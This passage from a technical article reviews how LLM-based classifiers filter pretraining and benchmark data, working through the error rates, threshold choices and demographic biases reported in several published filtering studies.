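For the last column, the researchers gave GPT-4o the same snippets and prompt a second time. Its answers varied even at the setting meant to prevent randomness. The two runs disagreed about text quality on roughly one snippet in eight, so part of the student's apparent error on that measure came from noise in GPT-4o's labels.

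Balanced accuracy doesn't show how clean the kept text is. GPT-4o passed only about 2.5% of snippets as relevant to artificial intelligence, and the student's published balanced accuracy of 95.7% is compatible with very different amounts of irrelevant text. If the student was right 95.7% of the time on both classes, GPT-4o would have rejected about 63% of the snippets the student kept. If the student made nearly all its mistakes on the relevant snippets, GPT-4o would have rejected hardly any of the kept ones.

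Zhang and colleagues asked people to judge the student only where it disagreed with GPT-4o. Groups of 13 annotators decided by majority vote on 100 such snippets for the mainstream-knowledge filter and 100 for the quality filter. They sided with the student on 54% of the mainstream-knowledge snippets and 53% of the quality snippets. With 100 snippets, the 95% interval around 54% runs from 44% to 63%, so neither model was clearly better.

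Showing annotators only the snippets on which student and teacher disagreed was a fair way to compare the two models, because snippets on which they agree can't favour either one. But it can't show how accurate the student is, because the two agreed on roughly 86% of snippets for text quality and the annotators saw none of those. The student would be right about 89% of the time overall if people endorsed 95% of the shared verdicts, but about 72% of the time if they endorsed 75%.

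### FinerWeb-10BT: judging single lines

*FinerWeb-10BT* used GPT-4o mini as the teacher to label 328,472 lines from 20,000 documents. The model marked each line as clean or described what was wrong with it, using 547 different descriptions. The researchers counted a line as clean if its description was very rare, or if most of the lines they sampled with that description looked fine. Another model, o1-preview, sorted the remaining descriptions into eight kinds of low-quality text, such as spam and navigation menus. In the end, 14% of lines counted as low-quality.

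Two people then reviewed 726 of the labelled lines and corrected any labels they disagreed with. Their agreement with the teacher on whether a line was clean, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 for one person and 0.67 for the other. Both could see the teacher's labels, which may have raised agreement. The paper reports no human check of the student, which filtered the full 10 billion tokens.

Measured against the teacher's labels on held-out lines, the student wrongly removed 9% of clean lines and caught about 76% of low-quality ones. Its published precision for clean lines was 0.88, so 12% of the lines it kept were low-quality. These figures are consistent only if about a third of the test lines were low-quality, compared with 14% of all the labelled lines. If 14% of the test lines had been low-quality, only about 4% of the kept lines would have been low-quality, but the share of removed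 lines that the teacher had labelled low-quality would have fallen from about 81% to 57%.

The researchers adjusted the student's scores for the final filter and tried two cut-offs, which removed 8% and 25% of the data. The teacher had marked 14% of the sample as low-quality. If it would have marked the same share of the full collection, then at least 11 of the 25 percentage points removed by the stricter cut-off were text it would have called clean.

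The filtered data still trained better models. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models five times on each version of the data and tested them on HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most plausible ending for a passage. Models trained on either filtered version reached the unfiltered models' best score in about 32% fewer steps. The paper reports a final gain of "0.1 points", but its plotted accuracies all lie between 0.24 and 0.31, so the gain must have been well below 0.1. The stricter cut-off did slightly better, despite the supposedly clean lines it removed. The researchers had not yet compared their filter with removing lines at random.

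### TBDFiltering: one verdict for a whole cluster

Busa-Fekete and colleagues filter text without training a student. Their method, TBDFiltering, sorts a collection into a tree, where large clusters split into smaller clusters of more similar text. Starting at the top, the teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores up to 100 passages from a cluster on a scale from 0 to 5. The method keeps the whole cluster if the average score is high enough and discards it if the average is low enough. Otherwise, it moves down to the smaller clusters and does the same there.

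The teacher is therefore used mostly where good and bad text are mixed. It read fewer than 10% of the passages in each collection, but for C4, a web collection of 394 million passages, that could still be up to 39 million calls to the teacher.

The method adds an error whenever a page differs from its neighbours. A careful explanation of mortgage law may sit in a cluster of estate agents' advertisements, and the filter will discard it with the rest. Suppose the method discards 90% of a collection, and 10% of the discarded pages are good, compared with 80% of the pages it keeps. The good pages it discards then make up 9% of the collection, and the good pages it keeps make up 8%. The filter has lost more than half of the good pages, even though 90% of its removals were right.

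Sampling adds a second error, because 100 passages give only an estimate of a cluster's average. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove a limit on this error for scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With *n* verdicts per cluster, *K* clusters in the final division and a permitted failure probability of *δ*, the margin is:

√(ln(1.3*K*/*δ*) ÷ *n*)

With 100 verdicts and a *δ* of 5%, the margin is 0.18 for a single cluster and 0.32 for 1,000 clusters, but the paper describes the error with 100 verdicts as roughly 0.01. The researchers used less cautious intervals in practice, but a 95% margin of 0.01 would still require the scores within a cluster to have a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a point on the teacher's scale. That is very little variation, although clusters do become more uniform further down the tree.

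Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested the method by ranking documents by their clusters' scores and training Gemma 3 models on the best 172 billion tokens. The models performed 1% to 5% better, in relative terms, on eight benchmarks than models trained without filtering. The method also beat FineWeb-Edu's classifier for the two smaller models and matched it for the largest, but the researchers call that comparison inconclusive because the two filters had different teachers. They report no human labels, so the results don't show how many good pages the method discarded because their clusters scored low.

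### When the full dataset differs from the sample

All 460,000 pages that FineWeb-Edu's teacher labelled came from a single 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. The student then filtered 96 snapshots, some more than ten years old. The 50,000 held-back pages came from the same snapshot as the rest of the labelled pages, so the F1 of 82% doesn't show how well the student performed on the other 95. According to the model card, performance may change on other datasets.

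A change in the base rate would alter the results even if the student's error rates stayed the same. In the 2024 pages, the teacher would have kept 9%, and 24% of the pages the student kept fell below the teacher's cut-off. If the teacher would have kept only 4% of an older snapshot, and the student made mistakes on good and bad pages at the same rates as before, 43% of the pages the student kept would fall below the cut-off. Older pages may also differ in layout and subject, which could change the error rates.

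Having the teacher label a few thousand random pages from each snapshot would reveal such changes with little compute. But the teacher may also label older pages differently than people would, and only human labels can reveal that.

### Auditing the student against people

In *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely*, Andrews (2026) describes a student classifier that searches 2.8 million pages of California police records for notices telling officers that they are under investigation. Andrews trained it on 1,186 pages labelled by LLMs and tested it on 462 other pages that people had reviewed. It found 93% of the notices, but 27% of the pages it selected were not notices. If it were used as a filter to keep notices, it would have a wrongful-removal rate of 7% and a residual error rate of 27%.

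Andrews decided against a more complicated design after checking it against human labels. Combining the student with a second classifier had raised scores in tests on the training data, where LLMs had supplied most of the labels, but the advantage disappeared on the human-reviewed pages. Andrews concludes that the pair had learned the teacher's quirks.

This check also has limits, because reviewers saw an LLM's label and the reason for it before they decided. The sample also favoured pages with words typical of notices, so about 24% of the test pages were notices, far more than in the full collection. Andrews warns against treating the results as estimates for all the records.

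The uncertainty matters most for pages that the student rates as very unlikely to be notices. No test page with a score below about 0.1 was a notice, and Andrews suggests that a pipeline could reject such pages, which make up 91% of the collection (about 2.6 million pages), without review. But the test set contained only 353 pages that were not notices, so the evidence that low-scoring pages contain no notices comes from at most 353 pages. Even if these had been a random sample of the low-scoring pages, the error rate could be as high as 0.85% by the rule of three, or about 22,000 missed notices. The true number is probably much lower, but showing that would take a large random sample of low-scoring pages.

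To audit a student classifier, a builder needs the same blind samples of removed and kept items as for any other filter. Labels collected through active learning can't replace these samples, because the system chose those items for being difficult. The sample should also cover different periods and kinds of writing, since an overall error rate can hide problems such as the scarcity of African American Language in FineWeb-Edu.

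Having the teacher label the same sample costs little and helps to locate the errors. Suppose people check 400 of the student's removals:

| Teacher's verdict | People would remove | People would keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 256 | 64 | 320 |
| Keep | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 296 | 104 | 400 |

These are the proportions from the earlier example, with *x* now measured at 50%, so removal precision is 74%. The teacher also makes 64 of the 104 mistakes, and more training labels from the same teacher and prompt are unlikely to fix them. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would avoid the other 40, but it would also keep the 40 bad pages that the current student correctly removes.

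## Error rates measured in published pipelines, and where to set the threshold

Published checks on filters rarely give all four error rates, but readers can often work out a missing one. Because the denominator of the earlier recall formula is the base rate, the formula rearranges to:

removal rate × removal precision = base rate × removal recall

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses this relation to estimate the share of wrong labels in an image dataset from the share that a detector flags. The two shares are equal only if the detector's precision and recall are equal. In one set of tests, nearly all the flagged labels were wrong, but the detector missed some errors, so the flagged share was 54% to 96% of the true share.

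### Filtering benchmark questions

The filter in *DKL* removes question-answer pairs that Llama 3.1 70B rates below 10 out of 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness. Three experts graded a chatbot's answers to the questions in 100 pairs, 50 from each of two technical manuals, and could also mark a pair as ill-formed if its question or reference answer was vague or incomplete. By majority vote they marked 24 pairs, and the filter had removed about 71% of these (17 pairs). With so few bad pairs, the true recall could be from about 51% to 85%.

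The filter removed 26% of all the pairs from the first manual and 32% from the second. If it removed the same shares of the experts' samples, it removed about 29 pairs, of which 17 were ill-formed and 12 were good. On that assumption, removal precision was about 59%, similar to what Cho and Lee found for their benchmark filters. The filter removed about 16% of the good pairs and reduced the share of ill-formed pairs from 24% to about 10%.

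*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* introduces PROBCT, a set of tests of whether language models are logically consistent. For example, a model that accepts that a golden retriever is a dog and that every dog is a mammal should also accept that a golden retriever is a mammal. A program built the test items from databases of facts, and GPT-5o-mini kept an item only if its sentences were grammatical, unambiguous, true and about well-known things.

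Two of the researchers judged 50 unfiltered items from each of the five sets. Each accepted at least 88% of the items the model kept. The published acceptance rates also show how many good items the model removed, counting an item as good if both researchers accepted it. Some results are ranges because the paper reports each researcher's verdicts on the kept items separately.

| Set | Items removed, of 50 | Good items among them | Removal precision | Wrongful-removal rate |
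|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 22 | 15 | 32% | 35% |
| Forward implication | 28 | 19–20 | 29–32% | 49–51% |
| Entity exclusivity | 12 | 6–7 | 42–50% | 14–17% |
| Negation | 27 | 9–10 | 63–67% | 29–32% |
| Spatial exclusivity | 25 | 1–3 | 88–96% | 4–13% |

Across all five sets, nearly half of the removed items were good, and the model removed about three in ten of the good items. It kept fewer items than the human judges accepted on every set except spatial exclusivity, where it kept 25 and they accepted 23. That set also had the highest share of bad items (54%), which helps explain its high removal precision.

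The researchers could tolerate these losses because they kept 5,479 of 10,000 candidates and could have generated more from the same databases. But *DKL* cleaned existing test sets, so each good pair it lost made its results less precise. The first manual's set shrank from 425 pairs to 313, which widens the margin of error on a model's score by about 17%.

### Finding wrong labels

A filter can also look for mislabeled items. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, did this for four datasets that record whether a text is factually consistent with its source. They gave 160 items from each dataset to four models, including GPT-4, with four prompts, and averaged the answers. Two of the researchers then judged every item where the averaged answer differed from the original label. They saw neither label and discussed their disagreements.

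The published percentages give these counts:

| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels the experts found wrong | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 63 | 27 | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 55 | 34 | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 36 | 10 | 28% |
| Total | 182 | 84 | 46% |

The models were therefore wrong in more than half of these disputes. They were more reliable when their confidence exceeded 95%, and the experts upheld more than two-thirds of those flags. A builder who deletes or changes labels automatically should use only the high-confidence flags, while one who has experts to read every flag can accept more false alarms.

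Nahum and colleagues assumed that a label was right whenever the models agreed with it, so recall is unknown. The 84 errors found are 13% of the 640 items. If 20% of the labels were wrong, the models found about two-thirds of the errors.

The same design affects the paper's finding that the models are better than earlier scores suggested. GPT-4's ROC-AUC, which measures how well it ranks consistent texts above inconsistent ones, rose from 0.81 to 0.93 after the corrections. Many of the original labels were clearly wrong, but the experts rechecked only disputed labels, so every correction favoured the models' combined answer.

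Later audits have produced higher figures from small or selected samples. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an LLM checked the answers to 1,047 questions that involve calculating medical scores. It flagged 279 as probably wrong, and physicians agreed with all seven of the flags they reviewed. If those seven were a random sample, the share of correct flags could still be as low as 65%.

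*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) used numerical checks to look for errors in mathematical statements that people or models had translated into formal language. In one dataset, the checks flagged 41 statements labelled "correct", and experts found real defects in all of them. In another, experts confirmed 8 of 12 such flags. An LLM that compared the meaning of the original and formal versions had missed many of these defects. When a program can calculate an error's consequences, this kind of check may be more reliable than an LLM's judgement.

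These figures also depend on the base rate of errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42% of the items it examined from two datasets of English sentences paired with logical formulas. If a program flagged items in such data at random, experts would still uphold about 42% of the flags. In Nahum and colleagues' datasets, where the known error rate was 13%, a 46% success rate is considerably better than chance.

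Some older methods train a model on the dataset itself and flag labels to which it assigns low probability. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labels on scanned documents, explains why this fails when errors are common and systematic. The dataset's makers never specified the boundaries between some categories, so the same mistakes recur throughout, and a model trained on the labels learns to repeat them. An LLM that has never seen the labels can't learn these mistakes from them, although it can still make its own mistakes when a category is vague.

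### Hazardous text in pretraining data

Documents containing dangerous knowledge are much rarer, and people who build filters for them rarely have a realistic set of labelled documents. The blocklist filter in *Deep Ignorance* flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 biological terms, which Llama 3.3 70B extracted from research papers. On a test set of 30,330 documents, it caught 98% of the hazardous ones, and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

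These rates can't be applied to the web. About 36% of the test documents were hazardous, and most of those were research papers on the same subjects as the papers that supplied the blocklist's terms, or rewritten versions of such papers. The test set included 7,664 web documents that Llama had labelled, but the researchers chose them from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so it caught every hazardous one. Including these documents raised recall from 98.0% to 98.2% only because of how they were chosen.

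The web documents are more useful for estimating precision. Llama labelled about 75,000 flagged web documents across the training and test data, 11% of them as hazardous. The strictest version of the filter deleted everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the 410 million pretraining documents. If the labelled documents were typical of the deleted ones, the filter deleted about 4 million documents that Llama would label hazardous and about 31 million that it would label harmless.

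Recall on the web depends on how many hazardous documents are among the 375 million that the blocklist did not flag. If 0.1% of the unflagged documents were hazardous, recall would be about 91%, and if 1% were, about 51%. People could distinguish these cases by reading 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged documents, since finding no hazardous ones would put the share below about 0.1%.

The classifier that rechecks flagged documents reduces these losses. The researchers tried two cut-offs for its score, which runs from 0 to 1. In the final stage of pretraining, which uses more scientific text, the removal rates were:

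| Filter | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 9.4% |
| Blocklist, then classifier with a cut-off of 0.0105 | 5.0% |
| Blocklist, then classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 | 2.0% |

They used the lower cut-off in most of their experiments because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. The classifier still kept nearly half of the documents that the blocklist alone would have deleted from this stage, with little apparent loss of safety. Filtering with the blocklist alone throughout reduced the model's average score on tests of hazardous biology from 39.7% to 29.9%. Adding the classifier in the final stage gave 30.4%, and the average score on general tests was about two points higher than with the blocklist alone.

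At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had models write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary science questions to produce harmless documents, and a version without the usual refusals answered questions about weapons to produce harmful ones. Given a written definition of harm, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified these documents with an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

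The ranking did not carry over to real data. Running Claude on every document would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small model alone and also tried adding Claude as a second step. The two-step filter slightly increased the trained model's score on harmful questions, which it was meant to reduce. They suggest that the real documents differed from the synthetic ones. They also read some of the documents the filter flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove, which is evidence of good precision but not of good recall.

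The researchers selected the cut-off by training models on data filtered at several thresholds. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. There was no significant loss on the harmless tests. Training models this way measures the effect the researchers cared about, but it can't separate the filter's mistakes from the influence of everything else in the training data.

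A document filter also has to remove a whole document to get rid of one passage. If 50 words of a 1,000-word article are medical, removing the article discards 19 other words for every medical one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoided this by filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous subjects and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology.

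Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on data from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. When token filtering and document filtering worsened predictions of medical text equally, token filtering worsened predictions of biology text less. They describe this as equal recall at higher precision, although they inferred both from the models' performance rather than by counting correct and incorrect removals.

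### Choosing a threshold by cost

A lower cut-off for suspicion removes more bad items and more good ones, so the right choice depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. Suppose an item has a probability *p* of being bad. Removing it costs *C*ᵣ if it is good, and keeping it costs *C*ₖ if it is bad. The expected cost of removing it is (1 − *p*)*C*ᵣ, and the expected cost of keeping it is *pC*ₖ. Removal is cheaper when:

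*p* > *C*ᵣ ÷ (*C*ᵣ + *C*ₖ)

If keeping a bad item does ten times as much harm as losing a good one, the builder should remove anything with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being bad. If losing a good item does four times as much harm as keeping a bad one, the threshold is 80%.

An LLM's score is usually not a probability, but human labels can turn it into one. Suppose an LLM scores 100,000 documents from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and people label a random sample at each score:

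| Score | Documents | Share bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 20% |
| 4 | 30,000 | 5% |
| 5 | 40,000 | 1% |

The next table gives the results of different cut-offs. The cheaper of the two mistakes costs one unit.

| Scores removed | Good documents lost | Bad documents kept | F1 | Cost if keeping a bad one is 10 times worse | Cost if losing a good one is 4 times worse |
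|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14,400 | – | 144,000 | 14,400 |
| 1 | 500 | 9,900 | 0.46 | 99,500 | **11,900** |
| 1–2 | 5,500 | 4,900 | **0.65** | 54,500 | 26,900 |
| 1–3 | 17,500 | 1,900 | 0.56 | **36,500** | 71,900 |
| 1–4 | 46,000 | 400 | 0.38 | 50,000 | 184,400 |

The first builder should remove text scored 1 to 3, and the second only text scored 1. Removing text scored 1 or 2 gives the best F1 score but is the wrong choice for both builders, because F1 ignores how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rathi and Radford used the cut-off with the best F1 in their main experiments, mainly to compare methods fairly. When they tested weaker classifiers, they found that a lower cut-off, which removes more text, could still make filtering highly effective for models trained with enough computing power.

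Removal precision can also mislead a builder who is choosing a cut-off. If the first builder removed documents that scored 1 to 4, 23% of the removed documents would be bad, which is above the 9% threshold. But only 5% of the documents that scored 4 are bad, so removing them does more harm than keeping them. The builder should check the share of bad documents among those that a change in the cut-off would affect, not the average over all removals.

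A published cut-off implies how much worse one kind of error is than the other only if the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities. If they were, the cut-off of 0.0105 in *Deep Ignorance* would mean that keeping a hazardous document is 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. Chen and colleagues' cut-off of 0.939 would mean that losing a harmless document is 15 times as bad as keeping a harmful one. The two teams probably didn't disagree this much. *Deep Ignorance* chose its cut-off because it removed about 5% of the final-stage data, and Chen and colleagues chose theirs from the performance of trained models. Either cut-off could produce a completely different filter if used with another classifier.

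The rule also assumes that every mistake of the same kind does the same harm. This is doubtful for hazardous knowledge, because a model may learn more from the first few documents on a subject than from the next thousand. In *DETER*, the largest model trained on filtered data needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as one trained on unfiltered data. If models learn as efficiently from the documents a filter misses, removing 99% of hazardous documents may reduce a model's hazardous knowledge by much less than 99%. *DETER* didn't vary the quality of its classifier, so its experiments leave this question open.

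### Ranking documents instead of removing them

Benchmark builders such as Cho and Lee can accept wrongful removals because a few hundred sound questions are usually enough. Wrongful removals matter more in web pretraining, where a model may need more text than the best sources contain. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Poolside, which makes coding models, changed its filter for this reason.

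Poolside trained both M.1 and the later XS.2 on more than 30 trillion tokens, from a pool of about 27 trillion distinct ones. For M.1, it filtered web pages strictly and ended up repeating its most valuable text too often, because it had to make up for the usable pages the filter discarded. For XS.2, it replaced what it calls a high-precision pipeline with a high-recall one.

Precision and recall here refer to the useful documents that Poolside keeps, so high precision means a low residual error rate and high recall means a low wrongful-removal rate. For removals, the change should have the opposite effect, raising precision and lowering recall, because Poolside now removes fewer documents and tries to be surer about each one.

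To define a useful document, Poolside rated examples from 0 to 5 on two scales, noise and information. A page full of menus and advertising can still contain a good explanation, which a single quality score might hide. Poolside concentrated its labelling on the poorest documents, where worthless pages are hardest to tell from merely untidy ones.

The new filter removes only documents that it classifies as pure noise with high confidence, which make up 25.8% of web samples. Propella, an open model, rates documents on properties such as educational value, information density and commercial bias. Poolside combines these ratings into one score, sorts the remaining documents into groups, and draws more heavily on the better groups for the training data.

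According to Poolside, this recovered roughly 34% of the high-quality documents that its earlier rules and classifiers had excluded. Taken literally, that figure means about two-thirds of those documents are still missing. If Poolside's own scoring model decided which documents were high-quality, the 34% again measures only disagreement between two automatic filters. The 25.8% is the share of web samples removed, whether or not they were useful. If 5% of those removals were mistakes, the filter would have lost useful documents amounting to 1.3% of the web samples. If 20% were mistakes, the loss would be 5.2%. A blind human check of a few hundred removed documents would show which error rate is closer to the real one.

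Poolside checked the boundaries between its groups using blind comparisons of pairs of documents from either side of each proposed boundary. These comparisons can confirm that one group is better than the next, but they can't show whether the worse group is worth including.

Ranking makes mistakes less final, but it doesn't remove them. If Poolside samples a quarter of a group, three-quarters of the good documents in that group are missing from the training run, just as if a filter had deleted them. To calculate a wrongful-removal rate for such a system, a builder has to weight each good document by its chance of being left out.

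By the cost rule, partial sampling is never better than the best simple cut-off. Suppose the builder in the example removes documents that scored 1, keeps a random quarter of those that scored 2 and a random half of those that scored 3, and keeps all the rest. This loses 10,250 good documents and keeps 4,650 bad ones. Removing all documents that scored 1 or 2 loses 5,500 good documents and keeps 4,900 bad ones, so sampling keeps 250 fewer bad documents but loses 4,750 more good ones.

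Sampling makes sense when a document's value depends on what else is in the dataset. The first thousand pages from amateur repair forums may teach a model things no other source covers, while the next million mostly repeat them. Poolside says it keeps some weaker material for this kind of diversity. A builder would have to train models with and without the weaker material to test that reasoning, because people judging single documents can't measure how much each one adds to the rest.

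## Whose writing the filters remove

An overall error rate averages over everyone whose writing is in a dataset, so it can be low even when a filter discards much of what one group wrote. Suppose a collection holds a million documents, 2% of them in a minority dialect, and 10% of the documents in each group are bad. The filter removes 90% of the bad documents in both groups, but very different shares of the good ones.

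| | Standard English | Minority dialect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good documents | 882,000 | 18,000 | 900,000 |
| Good documents removed | 26,460 | 7,200 | 33,660 |
| Wrongful-removal rate | 3% | 40% | 3.7% |

The filter makes the right decision on 95.6% of all documents. If it treated the dialect as well as it treats standard English, that figure would be 96.3%, a difference few builders would notice. Even a filter that deleted every good document in the dialect would have an overall wrongful-removal rate of only 4.9%.

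An ordinary check would probably miss the problem too. A random sample of 400 documents would contain about eight in the dialect. If seven of them were good and the filter had removed three of those seven, the 95% interval for the dialect's wrongful-removal rate would run from 16% to 75%. The builder could calculate this interval only if someone had recorded which documents were in the dialect.

### African American Language and sixteen filters

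In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of filters on a dialect. They compared African American Language (AAL) with White Mainstream English. AAL is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans speak, and White Mainstream English is the paper's name for the variety that schools and newspapers usually treat as standard.

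They first used a classifier developed on tweets to look for AAL in 12 pretraining collections. It found very little in any of them.

| Collection | Documents classified as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| C4 without its list of banned words | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The share of pages classified as AAL is 200 times as high in RedPajama-v2 as in FineWeb-Edu, but the two collections differ in many ways besides the educational filter. FineWeb is a better comparison because FineWeb-Edu is the part of it that the filter kept. The share fell by a factor of about 30 between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, so a page classified as AAL was roughly 30 times less likely to be kept than an average page. Some of those removals were surely correct by the filter's stated criterion, since song lyrics and forum posts seldom have much educational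 value for schoolchildren.

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 filters on all the RedPajama-v2 texts that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, and on an equal number that it rated at least 80% likely to be White Mainstream English. They put the scores on a common scale and compared the averages. Thirteen of the 16 filters scored AAL lower on average, so those filters are more likely to remove it.

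Six of the 16 filters relied on an LLM's judgement. One was FineWeb-Edu's student classifier, one asked an LLM directly about quality, and four were versions of the QuRating rater, each with its own criterion. Three of the 16 filters did not give AAL lower scores, and two of those were older filters that look for text resembling Wikipedia, so at least five of the six LLM-based filters gave AAL lower scores. The LLM-based filters therefore did no better than the others, and possibly worse.

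The two sets had the same number of texts, but their content differed. The AAL texts averaged 510 words or word pieces and the others 785, and many quality filters give longer texts higher scores. Removal rates also depend on the cut-off, so they can't be read from average scores. With samples this large, a gap of about a hundredth of a standard deviation would be statistically significant, so a count of 13 out of 16 doesn't measure how much text a builder would lose.

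More seriously, much of the "AAL" may not have been AAL. Three native speakers read a sample of the texts that the classifier had picked out of C4. They found features of the dialect in only about 30% of those it had rated at least 80% likely to be AAL. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. If the RedPajama-v2 texts were similar, most of the supposed AAL in the filter test was something else, including lists of search terms that a good filter should remove.

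The filters' scores also depended on the kind of text. When Deas and colleagues ran the filters on AAL from known sources, 11 of the 16 filters gave transcripts of conversations higher scores than both tweets and hip-hop lyrics, and 12 gave tweets higher scores than lyrics. Transcripts are scarce online, whereas at least 12% of the AAL documents in C4 overlap with published lyrics. Part of the gap between the dialects could therefore come from comparing lyrics with articles.

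The three annotators also judged whether texts with AAL features were appropriate for a language model to produce and whether they reinforced stereotypes. They rated 28.9% of such texts in C4 as inappropriate and 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes, but they hardly agreed on which ones. Cohen's kappa was 0.188 for appropriateness and −0.021 (slightly worse than chance) for stereotyping, compared with 0.747 for whether a text contained AAL features.

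The two low kappas are based on only about 14 shared texts per pair of annotators, so they are very uncertain. Deas and colleagues also left both terms undefined because they wanted personal views. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a builder couldn't use these labels to decide which removals were mistakes.

### Personal websites and school newspapers

Two earlier studies, which tested filters that didn't involve LLMs, had better information about who wrote each text. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page and extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations from those pages. It then ran ten filters, six that measured quality and four that detected English, on another page from each site.

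For most of the filters, Lucy and colleagues simulated deleting the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, so a group whose pages scored like everyone else's would lose 10% of them. A classifier that gave higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages shared on Reddit removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. When they instead kept only the top-scoring 10%, 38% of news correspondents' pages remained. Across the quality classifiers, pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

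The researchers expected organisations, which can pay for editing, to outscore individuals, but a set of hand-written rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores.

Geography mattered most for the filters that detect English. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Lucy and colleagues give two reasons. Sometimes a filter failed to recognise English text full of foreign names, which is clearly an error. In other cases, the page did mix English with Chinese or another language, and removing it was a mistake unless the builder wanted only pages entirely in English.

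In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter for OpenAI's GPT-3 from its published description. The filter estimates the probability that a text comes from books, Wikipedia or popular web pages rather than from the web at large. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, then compared the average scores of 968 schools with data on the surrounding areas.

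Schools in urban, educated and wealthy areas scored higher, as did larger schools. Each effect was small, but they add up. By the published estimates, a school in a fully urban county where 60% of nearby adults have degrees would score about 11 percentage points higher than one in a fully rural county where 20% have degrees and homes cost a quarter as much. But all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

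These figures don't show that the filter misjudged the rural articles, because nobody had graded them. Gururangan and colleagues found stronger evidence of error using 12,100 essays from an English exam for non-native speakers, which examiners had already marked. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with the marks (0.12). Among essays with the same mark, those about advertising scored 67 percentage points higher than those on the comparison topic. The scores depended mostly on the topic, so even a good writer would have been at a disadvantage if given a topic the filter scored low.

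### Tests of raters based on language models

Raters that learn from an LLM can also be tested on the *AboutMe* websites. *QuRating* (2024) trained a model on GPT-3.5's comparisons of pairs of texts, then used it to select 10% of the websites, giving higher-rated pages a better chance of selection. Selecting for educational value kept 16% of the pages about research and universities but only 6% of those about women's fashion. Selecting for required expertise kept 22% of the pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those by people who described themselves as a "mommy".

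Differences between regions were smaller. Selecting for educational value kept about 8% of pages from Eastern Asia and 10% from Northern Europe. But these figures depend on drawing pages at random. When the developers took the highest-rated 10% instead, which is closer to how a filter with a cut-off works, the gaps between groups became much wider. On Wikipedia articles, the ratings also favoured English over other languages, even though the developers had told GPT-3.5 to ignore language.

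Safety filters raise a related problem about the people a text mentions rather than its author. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters and three LLM guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl. Guardrails normally check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but dataset builders could also use them to clean data. All three guardrails flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people more often than sentences that mentioned cisgender people.

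| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| List of sexual terms | 48.5% | 76.8% |

The rates are so high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four pretraining filters had already flagged. This selection makes some of the comparisons hard to interpret. Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central America, against 26.2% for other regions. But 99.3% of the Central American sentences contained a word from the list of sexual terms, so Llama-Guard may have flagged them for sexual content. The figures can't show how often it would flag an ordinary sentence about Honduras.

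Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which to remove. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, which implies a removal precision of about 12% for the filters and 9% for the guardrails. However, Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so precision on typical text could be quite different. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of losing a sentence against the harm of keeping it, whereas a guardrail checks text against a list of prohibited content. They report the students' verdicts for all groups together, so readers can't tell whether the systems were wrong more often about transgender people.

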